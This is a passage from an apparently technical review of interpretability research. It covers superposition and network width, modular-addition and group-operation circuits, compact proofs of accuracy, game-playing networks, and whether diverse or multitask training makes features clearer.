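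Training a coding network on recipes as well adds features, but few inputs involve both subjects, so the number of features active at once may hardly change. A network could therefore take on many unrelated tasks without needing to be much wider. Its neurons would then each have more unrelated meanings, as the breadth explanation predicts.

Real features also differ in how common they are. When Guo and colleagues varied feature frequency, the network represented the rarest features last, and the critical width rose. Common features took up more of the space and suffered less interference. A network could therefore have clear features for everyday matters and badly mixed ones for unusual cases, which may be the cases safety researchers most want to understand.

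Liu and colleagues used a similar toy model to explain neural scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction loss falls as the model grows. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting a training setting called weight decay. With little superposition, the loss came from features the network did not represent, and the benefit of extra width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between them. Squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, where m is the network's width, so the loss did too for a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of open language models, the part of the loss that depended on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m.

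If language models are in this second regime, widening them should make their features interfere less. The evidence comes from the final layer, which converts activations into predictions, where Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, notes that these measurements do not identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Treating tokens as features also fixes the number of features, because a vocabulary doesn't grow when the model gets wider. The number of concepts inside the model might grow.

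Even with a fixed number of features, adding parameters reduces interference slowly. Liu and colleagues calculate that in the Chinchilla family of language models, the number of parameters grew as width to the power of 2.52. Ten times as many parameters therefore gave only about 2.5 times the width, which would reduce the typical overlap between features by 37%.

### Why larger networks learn rarer features

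A network has to both store features and compute with them, and computing takes many more neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that, for a broad class of problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Ten times as many neurons therefore raises the limit about 75 times. They conclude that parameter count is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect the total effort of interpreting a network to grow with its size, though a network may not reach the limit.

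*Why Larger Models Learn More*, a 2026 ICML machine-learning paper by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, examines which features a larger network adds. They trained small networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, which involve predicting numbers from other numbers. Some tasks were common and others rare, and all shared one layer. Every network could have learned any one of the tasks if trained on that task alone.

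Their first theorem is that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature contributes to solving it. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The fourth feature of the common task has a utility of about 0.059, while the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns four for the common task and none for the rare one. With a fifth dimension, it also learns the rare task's first feature.

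More training does not solve the problem for a small network. Each example of a rare task moves the weights a little in the right direction, but training on common tasks moves them back before the next example arrives. A wider network soon learns nearly all the features the common tasks need. A second theorem shows that training on those tasks then changes the weights only slightly, which lets progress on the rare task accumulate. Huang and colleagues checked this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the total number of examples the same. Between these batches, narrow networks forgot most of what they had learned about the task, while wide ones kept much of it.

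They found the same pattern in OLMo, an open family of language models, which they trained from scratch at sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed two invented tasks into ordinary text: comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could also answer examples not in the training data. Their activations contained more of the features the tasks require, such as the hidden order of the tokens.

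Huang and colleagues did not test whether the larger models' neurons were harder to interpret, and they looked for features they already knew the tasks needed. But their result complicates any comparison of networks by size. Two networks trained on identical text are exposed to the same range of tasks, yet the larger one may have learned many that the smaller one did not retain. An experimenter who changes only the parameter count therefore also changes the breadth of what the network has learned, and usually its capability.

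*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) models how the arrival of rarer features should affect individual neurons. In the model, a network has a limited capacity to give features their own "clean" neurons, and this capacity grows in proportion to the total number of neurons, N. The network gains most by isolating the most important features. If the importance of the r-th feature falls as 1/r^β, with β greater than 1, the number of clean neurons grows as N^(1/β). With β = 2, a network with 100 times as many neurons has ten times as many clean ones, so their share of the total falls to a tenth of its previous value.

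The model also predicts that as a network grows, its clean neurons become cleaner while the rest stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues report this pattern in both language and vision models. A researcher who picked the best neurons would find the larger network easier to understand, but one who picked neurons at random might find it harder.

### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router selects the few blocks, or experts, that process each token. Features in different experts can't interfere with one another, so the relevant ratio is the number of features per dimension within each expert. A simple version of the theory that counted only active neurons would instead suggest that the model must pack its features tightly, like a small network.

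Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with an extension of the toy model. They gave an ordinary, or dense, network 20 dimensions for 100 features, then divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, with a fifth to a quarter of the experts active at a time. Each dimension held fewer features as the number of experts increased, partly because the models stored fewer features overall. Models with few experts rebuilt the input less accurately than the dense network, but the gap narrowed as experts were added.

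Real models show a similar benefit. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 language models and limited how many neurons each probe could use. If a probe works with one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept well. Single-neuron probes did much better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, than on the dense OLMo-7B. The two models have about the same total number of parameters, so that number can't explain the difference. Across the models, neurons generally tracked concepts more clearly when the router sent each token to a smaller share of the experts.

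The size of that advantage is uncertain because the method favours mixtures of experts. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and any expert, which gave these models many more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

An expert can also be hard to interpret even when its neurons are clear. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and grouped them by meaning. All 20 would fall into one group if the expert were devoted to a single subject, and into about 17 if the features were selected at random. Experts averaged 10.8 groups in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Most experts therefore serve many unrelated purposes, which resembles superposition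 at the level of experts instead of neurons. Lasy and colleagues suggest that this is efficient because features from unrelated subjects are rarely active together, so they can share an expert with little interference.

Herbst and colleagues were more optimistic, describing experts as specialists in narrow operations such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They labelled each expert using text on which it was highly active, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at what causes the router to select an expert. Both could be right if an expert has one prominent function and many lesser ones. As with neurons, labels based only on the strongest examples could miss the lesser functions.

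### Testable predictions

A larger network may be easier to interpret because its features have more room, or harder because it has learned more of them. Superposition theory can therefore seem to explain any result, but it becomes testable when researchers can predict which of the two will happen.

| Change to the network | Effect on single neurons | Effect on the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| More width, with every feature already stored | clearer | no new features to explain |
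| More width, with rare features still to learn | more clean neurons, but a smaller share | more features to explain |
| More unrelated tasks at the same width | more mixed, unless the network drops some tasks | more features, up to the network's limit |
| Same total parameters, divided among more experts | clearer | no more features, but a router to explain |

The first row is the easiest to test, because researchers can use a small task for which they know every feature the network needs. Once the network has learned them all, widening it should reduce overlap roughly as 1/√m. If its neurons stayed just as mixed, the cause would have to be something other than a shortage of neurons.

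For the second row, researchers would need to score common and rare features separately, since an average could hide opposite trends. They could also use Huang and colleagues' method of adding an invented task to ordinary text, and vary only how often the task appears. At a fixed network size, the task's features should be absent when the task is very rare, share neurons with unrelated features when it is somewhat more common, and be easiest to isolate when it is frequent. In a larger network, both changes should happen at a lower frequency.

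## Are small networks trained on one task easy to understand?

If task breadth or parameter count explained all of the difficulty, a small network trained on one simple task should be easy to understand. The best-studied test is modular addition, in which two numbers are added and the sum is replaced by its remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock does this with a modulus of 12, so ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on the task with a modulus of 113. The network has 512 neurons and, judging by its layer sizes, about 227,000 parameters. The task has only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

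### Addition by rotation

The network adds numbers by turning them into angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk ÷ 113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the angles of the two inputs using standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

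On a clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. Ten is 300° and five is 150°, which add up to 450°, equivalent to 90°, or three o'clock. Three scores 1, but its neighbours, two and four, score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. With k = 5, each hour is 150° and the neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. The real network adds scores in the same way, but for five frequencies.

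Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights, the neurons and the outputs. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with that formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, but deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. The explanation therefore covers nearly all of the network's behaviour, and most of what it omits is slightly harmful noise. Finding this explanation took "significant amounts of manual effort", even for a network this small.

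The same network can also be compared at different levels of capability, with size and task held fixed. It first memorised its training examples, which were 30% of the possible questions, and failed on the rest. The rotation circuit then formed gradually, but accuracy on unseen questions jumped to nearly 100% only as the network lost what it had memorised. In that last phase, its weights became much more concentrated on a few frequencies. The more capable version was therefore easier to understand, as on the rising part of Olah's curve. People already knew the mathematics, so the result is not evidence about networks whose concepts are unfamiliar.

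### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Even a clear explanation of one network may not apply to the next. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and varied attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. They called the method of adding angles the clock. When they made attention uniform, they found a different method, which they called the pizza.

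A pizza network finds the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 8 + 7 and 10 + 5 both give 3, and both midpoints lie in the same direction from the centre, halfway between seven and eight. But the first midpoint is 97% of the way to the rim and the second only 26%, so the network gives the right answer a higher score for 8 + 7. For 9 + 3, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles. In one network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%. When the researchers isolated each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

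Many networks appeared to use neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have used an imperfect version of a known method.

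The difference between the clock and pizza circuits may also be smaller than it seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape each group's activations form across all pairs of inputs. In Zhong and colleagues' own clock network, they found the same filled disc as in the pizza network. They concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Their evidence is about how the first layer of neurons combines the inputs, so it revises the middle part of Nanda and colleagues' account more than the formula for the outputs.

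*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single template for all these methods, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. The networks use an approximate version, in which neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and several frequencies together leave only one candidate. This works even when the modulus is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a larger problem need not have a much longer explanation.

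These experiments also show that width and depth have different effects. In narrow networks, some first-layer neurons had traces of a second frequency, which faded as McCracken and colleagues widened the layers. Superposition theory predicts this when a network has already stored every feature it needs. Adding layers to a transformer was less helpful, because neurons after the first layer could mix two forms of wave. In the simplest networks, adding a layer or a trainable representation of the inputs cut the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, and they call for new interpretability tools because such basic questions about a well-understood task remain open.

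Some of the difficulty comes from the network's design. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) used an architecture simple enough that one can work out its weights for modular addition with pen and paper.

A circuit for addition can also be compact in a large, broad model. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with about 35,000 times as many parameters as Nanda and colleagues' network, uses the same 28 neurons in one layer to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Comparing these 28 neurons with the 512 in the small network would be unfair, because Llama has other layers that prepare the inputs and use the result. The circuit consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own, much like the frequencies in the small networks.

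### Rival explanations of the same network

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of objects with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the 120 ways of reordering five items, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Small networks can learn to combine reorderings perfectly, but researchers disagreed about how the networks do it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the idea of rotation in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A matrix, or grid of numbers, can represent each reordering, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network stores such matrices and multiplies them.

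In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort the reorderings into equal blocks called cosets, such as the 24 that put item 5 in first place. Each neuron helps rule out one such block, and 25 facts about which item is in which place are enough to identify the answer. Apart from one trivial case, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication.

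They tested their account on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not fit the account left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs left it at 100%, as the account predicted. Yet the dispute led them to write that "it is incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

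*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both accounts correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, and the network needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors. One common representation has five vectors and needs at least 25 neurons, while another with the same dimension has ten and needs at least 100. This difference explains why networks learn the first more often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues.

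Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, and found effects in the same direction. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the mechanism even when several of its predictions are correct.

Theorists have since tried to derive the solutions from the training process. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an idealised version of training, each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, the group equivalent of a single frequency. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to longer sequences and shows that networks learn the most important features first. Researchers could use results like these to avoid decoding each network separately, but the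 results depend on the task having a complete mathematical description.

### The cost of a complete explanation

Wu and colleagues compared the rival accounts more strictly by turning each one into a compact proof of a network's minimum accuracy. They trained 100 networks on reorderings of five items. A proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, while testing every input took 2.20 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100.

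In many of the failures, the network did depart from the explanation. One group of these networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. All the networks had the same architecture, the same task and essentially perfect accuracy, so neither breadth, size nor accuracy explains why Wu and colleagues understood only about half of them.

A complete explanation can take a lot of work even when the task is simpler still. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studied transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has only about 8,300 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, and no layers of ordinary neurons. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copies the number that gets the most attention.

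The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, using different amounts of this explanation. The table gives averages over 151 networks for three of them.

| Basis of the proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splitting the network into three paths and checking simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using more of the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

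The second proof is about four million times shorter than testing everything, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. The explanation is accurate, but the weights also contain small leftover values with no apparent pattern. These do little harm in practice, but a proof that doesn't show how they combine must allow for the worst case. Simplifying several matrices at once made the worst-case errors so large that the guarantee became useless.

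They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, people could understand almost everything a small network does and still need a very long argument to rule out exceptions. A weak guarantee does not always indicate poor understanding, because, as Wu and colleagues note, the assumptions used to turn an explanation into a proof may be stricter than necessary.

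Writing each proof by hand is another obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

The main problem was interaction between features. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron, so a proof that handled one feature at a time left large errors. Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions raised the share to 80% but also increased its reconstruction error by about 20%. The trade-off looked similar in language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. This obstacle therefore did not clearly worsen with parameter count, although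 larger models have more features and layers to cover.

### Two networks that play games

Board games are more complex than arithmetic because a network has to keep track of a changing situation. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with roughly 25 million parameters, to continue transcripts of Othello games with legal moves. The network was never shown the board or taught to win, but probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. Editing this internal board changed the network's predicted moves accordingly, so the network was using the information.

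Researchers first labelled each square black, white or empty. With those labels, linear probes did much worse than more complex ones, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent linear representations in world models of self-supervised sequence models*, found that linear probes succeed when the labels instead record whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent. The network's representation was clear, but it had seemed obscure because researchers were looking for the wrong concept.

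The board representation also appears in very different models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. This result doesn't explain how a network gets from the board to a legal move.

A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own, but OthelloGPT's version of this rule looks much longer. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, takes its title from the view that the network relies on many local rules instead of one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for such rules in individual neurons. If this view is right, each rule may be easy to state, but a full account has to list a great many of them.

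Sokoban is harder to play well, but a network's method for playing it may be easier to summarise. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can never pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partially reverse engineers a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has on the order of a million parameters and is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next.

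Those activations include grids that match the board. Taufeeque and colleagues call these grids path channels. Each channel stands for a direction, and a high value on a square means a box there will get pushed that way. Small sets of weights extend the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few moves, which lets another route form. Nobody programmed the network to plan, but its method resembles a search that works from both ends and backtracks when it gets stuck.

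The contrast with Othello-GPT may come more from architecture than from the games. The Sokoban network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every square, and a rule that researchers find in one corner holds across the whole board. Othello-GPT has no such constraint and can learn separate rules for different parts of the board.

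## Does more varied training make a network clearer?

In 2020, researchers including Olah proposed that the diversity of a network's training examples largely determines whether people can understand its features. Their evidence came from CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level.

### The CoinRun experiment

A program generates CoinRun levels at random, so a network that only memorises levels will do badly on new ones. The researchers' network takes a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels as input, with no memory of earlier frames. It outputs a probability for each action and a "value", an estimate of its chance of reaching the coin. It has five convolutional layers and, judging by its layer sizes, about 360,000 parameters.

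The researchers found features by calculating how much each activation in a hidden layer raised or lowered the value, then grouping activations that tended to act together. In the third convolutional layer, the groups matched objects in the game, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left. They tested the saw feature by removing its direction from the weights that take it as input. The edited network failed because of saws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, and its other failures did not increase. But when they made the saws invisible, the unedited network failed because of them in 32.2% of levels. The network therefore used the saw feature but evidently had other ways of detecting saws.

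They then trained networks of the same design on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers separately judged eight features per network on whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table shows the average results for each number of levels.

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
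|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Neither parameter count nor success on the training levels can explain the trend, because every network was the same size and success on those levels stayed above 99% throughout. But success on new levels rose along with diversity, so the experiment does not show which of the two made the features clearer. The features also did not become clearer at the same rate as success on new levels rose. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 percentage points while the features became no clearer. Between 3,000 and 10,000, it rose by less, yet the share of interpretable features nearly doubled.

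The researchers explain this in terms of generalisation, meaning success on examples that were not in the training data. Training on only 100 levels does little to make a network recognise saws. Instead, the network seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level, using irrelevant background objects as cues. This is overfitting, which is on Olah's list of possible causes.

The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied fits this explanation, because it became clearer as it stopped memorising, without any new training examples. Extra diversity was therefore unnecessary, though the original examples may already have been diverse enough.

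The CoinRun ratings were also noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges were not told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because a network's value estimates rise more smoothly when it has memorised its levels. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. The researchers described the results as "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

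### What counts as diverse enough

According to the diversity hypothesis, a network usually forms interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, "if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough" at that level. The hypothesis specifies a level because the layers of a network trained on the game CoinRun differed in how interpretable they were. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the clearest features were in the layer that locates objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised arrangements of colour. It also has only a few simple rules, and the later layers contained hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects.

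Low diversity can also leave a network with several equally good ways to reach an answer. Suppose its value estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end of a level comes into view, and a coin and a long wall always appear there together. The network could add one point for each, or it could add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, which would make the wall seem like a bad sign. The researchers suspected that correlations like this explained why some features had the opposite effect from what they expected. If coins and walls sometimes appeared separately, training would favor one solution.

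Later experiments with CoinRun showed that a lack of variety in training can also hide what a network has learned to pursue. When the coin was always at the right-hand end, some networks learned to move right instead of seeking the coin. Both strategies succeed in that case, even across thousands of different layouts. A researcher could find a clear coin feature in such a network and still be wrong about its goal.

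The original researchers tried to get clearer features from the CoinRun network by adding visual diversity. Their technique, generating images that strongly activate a neuron, works well on image classifiers but gave only featureless clouds of colour for most of the network. They redrew the game's characters and objects at random, added noise to the images and briefly tried training on images designed to fool the network. None of this helped noticeably. They thought this was because CoinRun requires little visual skill, so a network can rely on small patterns of pixels however varied the pictures are. They suggested that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires.

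That change makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. If varied training fails to produce clear features, a defender can always say that the task didn't require the variety. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure in advance how well a network could do with shortcuts. They could also separate diversity from generalisation by fixing the number of levels and improving generalisation another way, such as penalising large weights. The original researchers suggested that a large enough network might develop interpretable features even without diverse training. If so, adding parameters could partly substitute for adding examples.

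### From many examples to many tasks

Training on several tasks might discourage shortcuts too, because a trick that works for one task may fail on another. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, tested whether the number of tasks affects how a network arranges information. Their example is berries that vary in colour and shape. If the network represents colour in the same direction for every shape, a classifier trained to tell red from blue on round berries will also work on long ones. They call such a representation abstract.

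Johnston and Fusi generated inputs from five hidden variables, scrambled into a representation with about 190 dimensions. They trained networks to answer random yes-or-no questions that each depended on several of the variables. With only one question, the activations collapsed onto a line, because the network needed to keep only what determined the answer. With two, a flat two-dimensional arrangement began to appear. Once there were at least as many questions as variables, the networks represented all five variables in abstract form. Johnston and Fusi checked this by training classifiers on half of the possible values and testing them on the other half.

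The network trained on one question is in one sense the easiest to understand, since one number describes nearly everything it keeps. But that number mixes colour, shape and other variables to suit that question. The network trained on more questions needs a longer explanation, and each part of that explanation corresponds more closely to something in the world.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a version of this result for networks that gather noisy evidence over time. Each task asks on which side of a boundary a hidden point lies. If the network answers as accurately as the noise allows, its confidence reveals the distance from the estimated point to the boundary:

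distance = (σ ÷ √t) × Φ⁻¹(confidence)

Here σ is the amount of noise, t is the number of observations, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ ÷ √t is 0.1 and the hidden point has two coordinates. If the network is 84% confident that the point is to the right of a vertical line, its estimate is about 0.1 to the right of that line. If it is 98% confident that the point is above a horizontal line, its estimate is about 0.2 above that line. The two answers determine the point's estimated position, so the network must contain that position in some form. In general, determining the position requires at least as many tasks as coordinates, and no direction can be parallel to all the tasks' boundaries.

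The proof requires noise because, without it, the network could be completely certain of every answer, and its confidence would carry no information about distance. In experiments, networks trained without noise did not develop the same two-dimensional map. With noise, linear probes trained on three quarters of the map explained 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter, compared with 97% when they were trained on all four.

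Even so, most single neurons in the recurrent networks and transformers that Vafidis and colleagues examined responded to both coordinates. More tasks made the representation clearer only at the level of directions. A probe would find two clear directions, but a researcher looking at neurons one at a time would find them hard to interpret.

All these tasks also concern the same few variables. A tenth question about colour and shape helps the network represent those two more clearly, but a question about weight requires it to represent something new. Vafidis and colleagues expect richer tasks to produce a more detailed model of the world. Broader training can therefore make existing features clearer while adding new ones, so the whole network may take more effort to interpret even as each part becomes easier.

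### Networks that reuse their parts

In 2019, neuroscientists looked more directly at how networks divide work among tasks by training recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 tasks of the kind laboratories give animals, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. The units formed clusters that specialised in steps the tasks had in common. In one network, disabling one cluster ruined a task that required attending to the first of two signals but not the matching task for the second signal. Disabling another cluster damaged all the decision-making tasks tested.

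Whether such clusters appeared depended mostly on the activation function, the rule that converts a unit's total input into its output. The neuroscientists trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80% of the successful networks had over five clusters when they used one of two functions with no upper limit. With the two functions that level off, about 80% had only two clusters, the minimum the analysis allowed. All the networks learned the same 20 tasks, so task breadth cannot explain the difference.

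Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found some of the missing clusters, which did not align with individual units. They compared networks trained on one, two and 15 tasks by looking for fixed points, patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it during a delay and then responds in that direction. Its fixed points form a ring, with each position storing one direction. When the cue to respond arrives, the ring rotates so that the stored direction affects the output.

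A network that also learned to point in the opposite direction used the same ring for both tasks. The only difference was that, for the opposite direction, the network moved to that direction's position before storing it. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable mechanisms dynamical motifs. They expected that a network with plenty of units might build separate mechanisms, so they trained networks almost ten times larger and removed the noise. These networks still shared motifs, which suggests that a shortage of units does not cause the sharing.

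A broad network can be much easier to explain if its tasks share mechanisms. Suppose a network performs 15 tasks with three steps each. If every step had its own mechanism, there would be 45 to explain. If the tasks shared ten mechanisms, we would only have to explain those ten and list which ones each task uses. A sixteenth task might then add only one line to the list.

Driscoll and colleagues showed that a new task can also require little new learning from the network itself. They trained networks on two tasks that together included the steps for remembering a direction and pointing the opposite way. They then froze the connections between units and trained only the input that specifies the task. The networks learned the combined task about as quickly and as well as networks that had already learned 14 others. When the earlier tasks did not include the step for reversing a direction, learning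 was slower and less reliable. Their account of the motifs therefore predicted what the network could learn next, which is stronger evidence for the account than plausible labels for the motifs would be.

The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a set of networks for testing analysis methods, includes the 15-task network partly because its shared structure gives researchers a starting point. But the tasks were built from common steps, and Driscoll and colleagues suspect that this is why the networks were modular. Even so, three of the 15 tasks had steps so unusual that they seemed to need their own mechanisms. The method can also miss shared mechanisms, because it follows only one path between the inputs for two tasks, and another path might connect them.

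*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar division in 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. The networks used largely overlapping directions in activation space for four of the tasks. For the fifth, which required memory because the options appeared one after another, they used directions almost at right angles to the rest. That separation limits interference, but it also means an explanation of the first four tasks covers little of the fifth.

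Whether breadth helps therefore depends on what the tasks have in common. Training on a second memory task makes a network more likely to build a general memory mechanism, and gives researchers another way to test their account of that mechanism. Adding Roman history to a coding network's training may contribute little to its mechanisms for code while adding thousands of facts. Ordinary text falls between these cases, since unrelated subjects still share grammar and some kinds of reasoning.

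### Do more tasks leave fewer solutions?

A broader argument for training on many tasks is that each one rules out some ways of representing the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they learn more tasks. They expect parameter count to contribute too, because a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation and, they argue, has a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

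Convergence would help interpretability because researchers could reuse their explanations. In modular addition, an explanation of one network did not always apply to another. If broad training leaves only a few workable representations, understanding one broadly trained network should help researchers understand many others.

Huh and colleagues measured similarity by comparing which inputs each network treats as close together. For each input, they found its k nearest neighbours in both networks and calculated:

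alignment = number of neighbours in common ÷ k

They then averaged this over all the inputs. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also agreed more with image models about which items in a set of captioned Wikipedia pictures were similar. The highest score in that comparison was only 0.16 out of 1, so most neighbours still differed. With ten neighbours per item, that score would mean an average of 1.6 neighbours in common, well above the roughly 0.1 expected by chance in a collection of 1,000 items.

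In one comparison, CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, aligned with language models better than other image models did. They aligned less well after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. This training was narrower, but it also moved the models away from language, so the drop may reflect the kind of training more than its breadth.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions how much of the convergence is real. Some similarity scores rise with network width even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, and more layers give more chances of a high score. Random reshuffling shows how high a score would be by chance. After correcting for this, the trend towards agreement about the overall arrangement of inputs mostly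 disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

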